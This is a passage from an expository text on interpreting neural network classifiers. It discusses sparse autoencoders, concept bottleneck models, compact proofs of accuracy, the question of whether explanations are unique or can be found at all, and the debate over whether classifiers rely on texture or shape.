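A low loss does not guarantee a good explanation. Conerly, Templeton and colleagues described an improved way to train sparse autoencoders, but acknowledged that they had focused on lowering the loss and had not addressed the fact that the loss is not their ultimate objective.

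Researchers often measure a reconstruction's quality by R², the share of the variation in the original activity that it captures. A more direct check is the substitution test, in which they replace the layer's activity with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure the drop in accuracy.

The bar network shows why the two measures can disagree. Across all 512 images, the corner count C has a variance of 1, while V and H, which record whether each bar is complete, have variances of only about 0.11. A reconstruction can therefore score well by getting C right, even if it loses information about the bars.

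| What the reconstruction keeps | R² | Verdicts unchanged | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and C exactly; H is always set to its average, 0.125 | 91% | 511 of 512 | missed |
| V and H exactly; C is 0 if no corner is lit, and otherwise 2.13, its average when any corner is lit | 40% | 512 of 512 | recognised |

The reconstruction in the first row captures 91% of the variation but misses the only plus sign, because its highest possible score is 1 + 0.125 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.375. The other captures less than half as much but preserves every classification, because the only information the network needs is whether any corner is lit. The first reconstruction effectively classifies every image as not a plus sign, so its result on the substitution test also depends on how many test images are plus signs.

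Researchers can run a similar test on a circuit by keeping only some of a network's connections. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measures how well such a circuit does the job of the output unit for one category. Circuits reached 85% of the full network's score with a median of 5.0% of the connections, and reached their peak score with a median of 13.3%. The peak was often higher than the full network's score, with a median of 188% of it.

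In a network as large as AlexNet, 5% of the connections would still be about three million, too many for a short account. A circuit that scores higher than the full network also behaves differently from it. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways, and that a circuit for a single category leaves this inhibition out. If so, the circuit would not faithfully explain how the network recognises the category, even though it recognises the category well.

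### The 32,000 features of DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. DINOv2 computes 768 activations for each image patch. The autoencoder learned 32,000 features from 1.4 million ImageNet images. The researchers limited the number of active features to about eight per patch, instead of penalising active features.

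Sparse autoencoders often find different features when retrained on the same network, which makes it doubtful that any one set describes features the network actually uses. To make the set more stable, Fel and colleagues required each feature direction to be a weighted average of activations from real images.

The reconstruction captured more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activity, which is impressive for eight features at a time. But as the bar network shows, a classification can depend on a small part of the variation, so we can't tell from this figure alone how many classifications the features would preserve.

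DINOv2 doesn't name kinds of objects, so researchers train a linear classifier, a single layer of weights, on its activations. Because this layer and the reconstruction both compute weighted sums, researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to the score for each kind of object. If a feature has an average activation of 0.5, and each unit of activation adds 4 to the "rabbit" score, the feature adds 2 on average. This account of the step from activations to scores is faithful and complete, except for what the reconstruction leaves out.

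A feature can be hard to explain from the patches where it is active. For rabbits, foxes, cats and several other kinds, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere in the picture except on the animal. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the feature disappeared, although the background was still there. A researcher who looked only at the active patches might therefore mislabel it as a "grass" or "background" feature. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" concepts, meaning roughly that the object is in the image but not in this patch.

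This shows why the method's last step, changing something and observing the result, matters for choosing a name as well as testing it. It also shows that a correct name can be uninformative. The name "there is a rabbit elsewhere in the picture" presupposes the ability to recognise rabbits, which is what we wanted to explain. An informative account would have to show how earlier layers compute the feature from simpler ones.

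Fel and colleagues could describe some other features more simply. A linear model can also use DINOv2's activity to estimate how far away things are. The researchers studied the 100 most important features for this task by altering images, for example by blurring shadows or smoothing textures. They found three main groups, which responded to lines of perspective, to shadows, and to sudden changes in fine detail, though some features responded to a mixture. These descriptions are informative because a reader can understand them without already being able to judge distance from a photograph.

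The full list of features is much longer than the description of one image. The directions alone take about 24.6 million numbers (32,000 directions with 768 numbers each), and they cover only one layer. Short names would reduce this, but only to the extent that each name lets a reader predict the feature's activity.

A list of directions may also be the wrong kind of explanation. Fel and colleagues found more clusters of similar directions than they would expect if the network were packing in as many separate features as possible. They also found three features that were active throughout the dataset and indicated a patch's position. They propose that each patch's activity is a sum of several mixtures of typical examples. One mixture might place a patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and another near "fluffy" among textures. They treat this as a hypothesis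 that has some support in the data but is not yet established. If they are right, a good explanation would describe regions around typical examples rather than directions.

### Letting another network choose the names

Nobody can study 32,000 features as closely as Cammarata and his colleagues studied ten. In the papers that Holmberg and colleagues reviewed, people supplied the concepts, either in advance or when interpreting the results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automates most of this work. It uses a network such as CLIP to name units, and can also name the features of a sparse autoencoder.

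SemanticLens collects the images that most strongly activate a unit and crops each one to the part responsible for the activation. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, which SemanticLens treats as a direction and averages across the crops. In experiments on ImageNet, about 30 images were enough for the average to settle. CLIP also turns each phrase on a prepared list into a direction. SemanticLens names the unit with the phrase whose direction is closest to the average, or leaves it unnamed if none is close enough.

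The method measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. This can give unreliable names to polysemantic units, which respond to several things. If half of a unit's images show cats and half show cars, and CLIP places cats and cars at right angles, the average lies halfway between them and has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Depending on the cut-off, the unit might be named "cat", "car" or nothing. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also measure how varied a unit's images are, to identify polysemantic units.

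Names chosen this way are explicit, but they are weaker evidence than the work on curve detectors. They describe only what activates a unit most strongly, and nearly half of the curve detector's activity came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The names are also limited to the prepared list. Finally, the method relies on CLIP to match phrases to images, and CLIP's own ability to recognise cats and cars needs explaining too.

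The method helps show what an account leaves out. Given lists of the concepts that a classifier should and should not use, it sorts the units into valid, spurious and unexpected. Many unexpected units would mean that the lists do not yet describe the classifier well, even if every name already assigned is correct. Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to melanoma classifiers to see how well the classifiers' features agree with the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs that doctors use for this skin cancer.

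### Classifying from named concepts alone

Researchers can also build a network that has to use named concepts, instead of naming features in a finished one. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network turns the image into scores for a fixed list of concepts, such as "red head" or "hooked beak". The second part receives only these scores and uses them to classify the image, for example by species of bird. If the model is as accurate as an unrestricted network trained on the same images, this suggests that the named concepts are enough for the task.

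For the plus sign, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy the restriction loses. If the only concepts on the list are "complete vertical bar" and "complete horizontal bar", a model that outputs yes when both are present accepts the plus sign, but also the 15 images that have both bars and at least one lit corner. It is right on 497 of the 512 images (97.1%), while the unrestricted bar network is right on all of them. Adding "any corner lit" to the list would allow the model to classify every image correctly.

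But the gap can also close for the wrong reason. Concept scores are usually graded numbers, and training can lead them to carry information that their names don't mention. Researchers call this leakage. In our example, the score for the vertical bar might be 1 when the bar is complete and no corner is lit, 0.9 when the bar is complete and a corner is lit, and 0 when the bar is incomplete. The horizontal bar's score is simply 1 or 0. The second part of the model can then use this rule:

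answer yes if vertical score + horizontal score > 1.95

The plus sign scores 2 and passes. An image with both bars and a lit corner scores 1.9 and fails. The model is now right on all 512 images, and its concept scores, when rounded, are correct for both bars. Yet the explanation "it recognises a plus sign by its two bars" is false, because the model also uses the corners. It encodes them in the difference between 0.9 and 1, which rounding removes.

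Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the second part of the model can reveal this kind of leakage. Here, accuracy falls back to 97.1%, which shows that the names alone were not enough. But rounding can also remove legitimate information, such as how sure the model is that a bird's head is red, so a fall in accuracy does not always mean leakage.

Even without leakage, the named concepts in a concept bottleneck model explain only its second part, the step from concepts to label. The first part, which goes from pixels to concepts such as "hooked beak", is an ordinary neural network with unnamed features. If the model performs well, that shows the kind can be recognised from the named concepts, but an unrestricted classifier may recognise it differently.

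### A network with readable weights

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes a network in which people can interpret every learned weight. The network detects students who "game the system" in algebra software, for example by guessing or by clicking through hints until the answer appears.

The network's input is a series of five actions instead of an image. Each action has yes-or-no features, such as whether the student asked for help or gave an answer similar to the last one. Earlier researchers designed these features by asking an expert to think aloud while judging students' actions. The expert also helped them write 13 patterns that indicate gaming. In one, a student asks for help while looking for the final hint, gives a wrong answer, and then gives a similar wrong answer.

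Pinto and Paquette designed their network to learn patterns of the same form. Training pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and a weight near 1 means a certain feature must be present at a certain step. The network outputs yes if a student's actions completely match at least one pattern, and no otherwise. The final network has 132 patterns and no other learned weights.

On actions it had not seen during training, the network was right 90.9% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 6% of the examples showed gaming, so a program that always answered no would have been right about 94% of the time. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

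kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From the network's reported error rates, we can calculate that chance agreement would be about 86.6%. This gives (0.909 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or about 0.32. A program that always answered no would have a kappa of 0. Pinto and Paquette compare their result with those of three earlier systems:

| System | Kappa on test data |
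|---|---|
| Combination of several classifiers, using features derived from the expert's analysis | 0.376 |
| The expert's 13 patterns | 0.330 |
| Pinto and Paquette's network, with 132 patterns | 0.319 |
| Earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 |

The readable network performed almost as well as the expert's patterns. The most accurate system was harder to read, but the systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a system loses by being readable.

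Among the accounts in this section, this one comes closest to meeting all four demands. It is explicit because someone could apply the patterns by hand, complete because the patterns account for every classification, including the mistakes, and faithful because the network classifies by matching them. It is less clearly informative. The 132 patterns require an average of 12 features each, or nearly 1,600 conditions in total, compared with about 65 for the expert's patterns. None of the expert's patterns is among the 132. Pinto and Paquette had not yet tested whether people can use the learned patterns to predict the network's classifications, though they planned to.

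The network also starts from features that people had already named. Pinto and Paquette point out that such features are often unavailable. A classifier for photographs would first have to compute features such as "wheel" or "beak" from the pixels, and a complete account would have to explain how it computes them.

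## Reasons why an informative account might not exist

Nobody has yet given an informative and complete account of a large image classifier. The work may be slow, since studying ten curve detectors alone took months, or there may be no short, readable account to find. There are five reasons to suspect the latter. A complete account might be too long, or it might need concepts that people lack. Several incompatible accounts might fit the same network. Finding one might be impractical. Some of what the network does might also be a coincidence.

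### Weak features and memorised exceptions

An account can be short if a few features determine most of a classifier's answers. Suppose instead that a classifier adds up 1,000 features, which vary independently and count equally, and answers "dog" when the total is above average. Predicting its answer from 100 of these features would be right about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Using 500 features gives 75%, and it takes 900 to reach 90%.

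A network that uses many features can still have a short account. A tally network for a much larger plus sign might add up 1,000 pixels, but "count the lit pixels in the cross and subtract the lit ones outside it" describes what it does with all of them. The account becomes long only if the features share nothing that would let us describe them together.

Memorised labels are the extreme case. Suppose a network is trained to reproduce labels assigned by coin toss to each of the 512 possible black-and-white 3×3 images. A complete account of this network would almost certainly have to be about as long as the 512-bit list of labels. There are 2⁵¹² possible lists but fewer than 2⁵⁰² descriptions of 501 bits or less, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself.

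A network might have a separate unit for each image it accepts. A list of those images, with the statement that the network has a detector for each one, would then be an explicit, faithful and complete explanation, and it could take up less space than the weights. But a reader could not learn from it why one image is on the list and another is not, because there would be no reason. If the network stored the labels without any waste, the list would not save space either.

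Real classifiers learn from labels that mostly do have a pattern. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may have memorised some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". How much of a network's behaviour has a short explanation is therefore an empirical question.

### Compact proofs

One measure of an explanation's informativeness is how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate. The obvious way to prove that the tally network recognises plus signs is to run it on all 512 images. Someone who understands the network can give a shorter proof without running it. If any pixel in the cross is unlit or any corner is lit, the score falls below zero, so only the plus sign can pass.

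Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers they had trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention a transformer gives each item in its input sets how much that item contributes to the output. In these networks, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, and the network copied whatever it attended to. This usually works, but when the input is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so the explanation alone doesn't guarantee the right answer.

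The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which relied on this explanation to different degrees. Each produced a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The table gives the results for three of the strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) |
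| The network's division into separate pathways | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| The full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The middle proof works because this kind of transformer must be right on an input if it is right on every simpler sequence made from the input's largest number, its last number and at most one other number in it. Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every input, and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

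The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. This makes the proofs another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Some of that loss reflects the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding up two varying quantities, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9%.

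Gross and colleagues also found evidence that the strength of the guarantee depends on how faithful the explanation is. When a network fitted the simple description of attention more closely, a proof of the same length tended to guarantee more. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to test an explanation found by any other method, and that explanations do better on this test if they are accurate and simple.

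The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. If an explanation leaves out 10,000 errors of 0.01 each and their signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1. But a proof that includes no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 100. In the trained networks, the researchers could approximate several tables of weights with small errors, but assuming the worst about how these errors combined gave an estimate orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable description of why such errors don't build up.

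*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a harder task. The researchers trained 100 networks to take two rearrangements of five objects and find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of them. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not work as the explanation described. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though the task has an exact mathematical definition and each network has a single hidden layer.

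In both studies, people wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, researchers could build such a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct several layers at once. The method gives a meaningful bound for some single layers of a small language model, but not yet for a whole model, because the errors are too large.

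The same work has a result relevant to weak features. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each unit accounted for only 30% of the total strength of all features acting on that unit. When the researchers added a training penalty that discouraged features from acting on the same unit, the strongest feature's share rose to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

They also tested keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in a middle layer. For the same language model, this preserved 10% of what the full set of features achieved with the ordinary crosscoder, and 63% with a crosscoder trained under a moderate penalty. So a behaviour can seem to rest on many weak features partly because of how researchers chose the features, and a better choice may shorten the account.

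### Concepts that people lack

There may be no words for the right features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish C_M, the set of concepts that a network uses, from C_H, the set that a person understands. Some concepts in C_M but not in C_H are merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. A concept is alien if it affects what the network does but nobody could ever translate it into human terms.

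The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that there are no alien concepts, and the weak principle is that they account for little of what matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict both principles to systems within some "explanatory complexity class". Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and they suggest that perhaps any intelligence above a certain level can likewise understand any other of the same class. They leave it to others to define the class and to prove or refute the principles, so for now the analogy only suggests that the principles might hold.

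Every unit in a network has a formula that anyone who can do arithmetic can follow, even if the unit responds to a property with no name. Unit P in the third plus-sign network responds to such a property, and its formula fits on one line. A property would be alien only if every description of it in terms that people understand were too long for them to use. If so, the problem of vocabulary is largely the problem of length, with the added question of how long a description people can learn to handle.

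Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, thinks that a network's internal states are "non-concepts", which have no intuitive equivalent and which people can represent only in terms of what they are not. His main evidence is that feature visualisation without added constraints often produces meaningless high-frequency patterns. To get a recognisable picture, researchers add a constraint that favours images resembling natural photographs, so the result looks familiar partly because of what they added.

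Offert's example is a classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornographic images. Gabriel Goh generated images that the network rated as least pornographic, and they showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. The network had apparently learned something specific from the harmless images in its training data, even though "not pornographic" would seem to be definable only by negation. This example counts against Offert's general claim as much as for it. The network's category did not match the human one, but Goh could describe it in a few words.

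In an older argument, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky claimed that exact explanations need a vocabulary below the level of ordinary concepts. He proposed in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that intuitive thought works like a neural network in which each concept is a pattern over many units. He claimed that such a system can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only at the level of the units. In his view, laws stated in terms of concepts are approximations, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

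The bar network illustrates his point. The explanation "it answers yes when both bars are complete and no corner is lit" is exactly right for black-and-white images but only roughly right for shades of grey, because the network still accepts a plus sign with a dimmed centre as long as the centre's brightness stays above 0.75. The concept of a complete bar doesn't determine this limit, and the exact law is stated in terms of the brightness of individual pixels.

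Smolensky offered this as a hypothesis about the mind, and it does not follow from the mathematics of networks in general. Even if it is true of image classifiers, it rules out only exact accounts. Newton's mechanics is inexact but still explains the motion of the planets very well. The hypothesis also concerns the concepts that people already use for a task. Researchers can introduce new ones, as physicists did with "spin" and "entropy", which now seem ordinary to anyone who has studied them. Researchers have begun teaching networks' concepts to experts to test whether people can learn them in the same way.

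### Several accounts that fit the same network

A network may have too many accounts rather than none. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of their XOR network that could each compute XOR alone. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for activity in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, meaning that changing a step always had the same effect as changing the matching activity. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

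More training runs gave similar results. Widening each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of readings of working parts from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for candidate algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one working part with exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but using more than four functions didn't reduce them further.

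Many of these accounts may be compatible. If a network computes the same answer in two places and adds the results, each place can produce the answer alone, but the correct account is that the network uses both. Many of the accounts may also arise because Méloux and colleagues had to treat each unit as a yes-or-no logic gate. A unit that adds two binary inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. It looks like an OR gate if 1 and above count as "yes", and like an AND gate if only 2 does. Saying that the unit adds its inputs describes it better than either label, so there is no need to choose between them.

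*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. It examines the swap test, in which researchers copy part of a network's activity from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as it would if the network followed a proposed algorithm. Forcing V to 1 in the bar network was a simple test of this kind. Because a step of the algorithm may be spread over many units, researchers first use an alignment map to convert a layer's activity into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back.

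The original version of this method allowed only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as digital images do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
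3. Every possible answer is reachable from every layer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, that each input produces distinct activations in a layer. Under this assumption, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations and arrange the new coordinates so that every swap gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is no evidence of how the network works, because the map can contain whatever is needed to produce it.

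Sutter and colleagues then tested whether maps like this can be found in practice. One experiment used small networks that take two pairs of items and report whether both pairs contain matching items or neither does. With linear maps, the networks matched two of the candidate algorithms much less closely in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer. Even untrained networks with random weights passed more than 80% of the swap tests.

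Another experiment used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. Non-linear maps perfectly matched models of every size to an algorithm for this task, even when the weights were random and the model could not do the task.

These results discredit the unrestricted test more than explanation itself. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training, and their success over time broadly followed the model's ability to do the task. A restricted test can therefore distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has not. The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. For one algorithm in the first experiment, even the non-linear maps passed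 only about half of the tests. The researchers suspect these maps were not complex enough.

Sutter and colleagues call the remaining difficulty a dilemma because some networks do seem to store information non-linearly. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss this information, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. A natural compromise is to count the map towards the length of the account, as Gauderis and colleagues do with corrections. A map that contains its own solution to the task would then make the account longer. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who studied an earlier method debated similar remedies without reaching agreement.

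Sometimes further work shows that two rival accounts were describing the same thing. Two teams had published different explanations of networks that combine rearrangements. One team held that the networks multiply matrices, and the other that they sort rearrangements into certain groups. Wu and colleagues later found that each team had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. In their analysis, a unit's response to an input has the structure that Wu and colleagues propose if and only if it has the properties that both earlier teams described.

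Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of testing an explanation. They repeated the other researchers' interventions on a network for which the grouping explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. By contrast, a compact proof based on that explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. They warn against reading too much into this failure, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

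Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that an explanation is not unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's or Hamilton's formulation of mechanics and get the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several accounts of it, but anyone who wants to know how it recognises dogs can accept them only if they all describe the same mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Even if they are right, researchers still need a test that can identify that explanation.

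### Accounts that nobody can afford to find

A good account might exist but be too hard to find, because there are too many candidates to check. The XOR network has 18 connections between its units, so there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, ways to choose which connections to keep, and a computer can check them all. With five units in each hidden layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion possibilities, and Méloux and colleagues had to restrict their search to parts that left out more than 30% of the network. For AlexNet, with 62 million weights, the number of possibilities has more than 18 million digits.

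These numbers don't prove that the search is infeasible, because a cleverer method might not have to try every possibility. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether such methods could exist in *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2024). They considered many versions of the search for a circuit in a simple layered network, such as finding the smallest part that gives the same answer as the whole. Many versions are intractable, meaning no method can solve them efficiently for every network unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Several stayed intractable even when they limited features of the network or the circuit, or accepted an approximate answer.

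They also found more modest versions that a computer can solve efficiently. For example, a researcher can remove one connection, check whether the network still gives the right answers on a set of test images, and put the connection back if it doesn't. She repeats this until she can't remove any single connection without changing an answer, which takes a manageable number of checks. But a completely different circuit might be much smaller, and ruling that out is hard.

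Intractability in the worst case means that no efficient method works for every network, but one might still work for trained image classifiers. Planning timetables and checking computer chip designs are also intractable in the worst case, yet programs routinely solve large examples because real examples have structure that helps. Training may leave similar structure in networks, such as the symmetry of the curve detectors. However, no theorem guarantees this structure, and people can deliberately construct networks whose behaviour is hard to understand by inspection.

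Méloux and colleagues take the complexity results as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits. The results matter less for whether an account exists, since a number can have two prime factors even if no computer can find them. But they do affect whether a failed search is informative. Researchers who look for a short account and find none may have learned something about the network or only about their method. Gauderis and colleagues mention a recent measure called epiplexity, which is meant to capture only the structure that an observer with limited computing power could extract. A measure of that kind would exclude an account that nobody could find.

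### Regularities with no reason behind them

A network might also behave regularly for no reason that anyone could state, except that the arithmetic happens to come out that way, as the errors that cancelled in Gross and colleagues' networks suggest. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that this does not happen on a large scale in mathematics, and that if something looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

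The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment and also funded Gross and colleagues' work, has turned this idea into a precise conjecture. Eric Neyman presented it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which take a string of bits and return another of the same length, with each possible output coming from exactly one input. The strings have 3n bits, and the regularity is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

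With n = 10, the strings have 30 bits and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with no such cases needs an explanation.

The conjecture says that there is an efficient checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, which plays the part of the reason. It requires two things of the program:

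1. For every circuit that has the regularity, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept it.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The program may accept some circuits that lack the regularity, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones, so the advice does not have to be a proof. This makes the conjecture weaker than the claim that every such regularity has a short proof, a claim that many computer scientists would expect to be false.

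Neyman presented the conjecture as an open problem. Refuting it would be difficult. If all statements of this type had short proofs, the proofs could serve as advice and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore show that some of these statements have no short proofs, which would settle a famous open question about the limits of efficient proof.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not guarantee a short or readable explanation of a classifier. "Reasonably short" here means that the length of the advice grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. If that power were two, the advice explaining a regularity in a network with 62 million weights could be millions of times longer than the network. The advice also needs to be usable only by a program, so people might not be able to read it. A refutation would matter more for the strong form of the question, because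 it would show that some circuits have a striking regularity with no explanation that meets even these loose requirements.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make it accurate, so its accuracy is not a coincidence. That explains why its verdicts are mostly right, but not how the network reaches them. Coincidence is more plausible in individual verdicts. Thousands of small weights may happen to add up so that one blurred photograph of a wolf passes as a dog and a nearly identical one does not. The arithmetic explains both verdicts, but there may be no shorter explanation of why they differ. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with such noise by giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning about what typically happens. An account could then treat the small weights as noise, but it would leave some verdicts unexplained.

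### The strong and the weak form

The strong form of the claim covers every network and every verdict, so the network that memorised coin tosses refutes it, unless a bare list counts as informative. Alien concepts and coincidences could be further exceptions. If Smolensky's hypothesis holds for image classifiers, exceptions would be common.

Length is the main threat to the weak form, which requires an account of most verdicts in most cases. The weak form would fail if ordinary classifiers based most of their verdicts on features that are individually weak and have no shorter joint description. Alien concepts would also threaten it if they decided most verdicts, but nobody has shown that they do. Coincidence is a smaller threat, because a verdict that depends on how thousands of tiny contributions happen to add up is likely to be close, and most verdicts may not be.

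The other two reasons do not show that an account is missing. If several accounts fit a network, at least one does, though researchers may be wrong about which is faithful. If the search takes too many resources, an account may exist that no one ever finds. Both reasons make the weak form harder to confirm, and the difficulty of searching also makes it harder to refute.

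## Whether classifiers recognise by unnoticed cues

According to the unnoticed-cue model, a recogniser's verdict depends on cues that he does not notice but that someone else could find and describe. The novices who learned to sort chick photographs from a one-page sheet show that people can sometimes turn such cues into instructions. If classifiers fit the model too, someone should be able to turn their cues into instructions as well. Testing this requires different experiments, because researchers usually can't question a network, but they can rebuild it, retrain it and edit its inputs as often as they like.

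### Classifying from small patches

To find out whether small parts of an image are enough for recognition, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use anything else. Their BagNet is a version of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. It receives images of 224 × 224 pixels but analyses them in overlapping patches of at most 33 × 33. For each patch, it computes how strongly the patch counts towards each of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds, and then it takes an average:

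score for "tench" = average, over all patches, of the evidence for "tench" in the patch

BagNet averages the evidence from small patches of an image, regardless of their order, so it ignores how the parts of an object fit together. An image of five loose wheels would count more towards "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet nevertheless put the correct kind among its five highest scores for 87.6% of test images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of only 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

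Brendel and Bethge then looked at the image patches that contributed most to each class. BagNet recognised book jackets mainly by the text on them, and grooms by the place where a suit meets a neck. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to be photographed holding up their catch. Someone who has never seen a tench could learn this cue in a few seconds.

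The cues also explain some of BagNet's mistakes. It classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the picture included slices of green cucumber, whose edges look like the edge of an apple.

BagNet therefore has separate cues by design. But as in a concept bottleneck model, only the last step is easy to explain, because a 50-layer network still computes the evidence in each patch.

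Ordinary networks might combine their cues differently. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering parts of an image one at a time and then all together. Suppose covering a wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 3 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1. If the network treats them as separate cues, covering both lowers the score by 4. Any other total means the parts interact, as they do when a network recognises an object as a whole. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed few of these interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more of them, so the description in terms of separate cues fits those networks less well.

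### Texture, shape and what to call a cue

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks classify images by shape or texture when the two conflict. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

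The preference for texture depended heavily on the training images. Geirhos and his colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the object's class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time.

For several years, researchers commonly cited this as the main difference between human and machine recognition. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment could not support this conclusion. The added textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of the 16 kinds, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

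Burgert and his colleagues also point out that a network may prefer one cue when cues conflict but rely more on another in ordinary images. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller shapes such as ears and wheels, while people kept 76%. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

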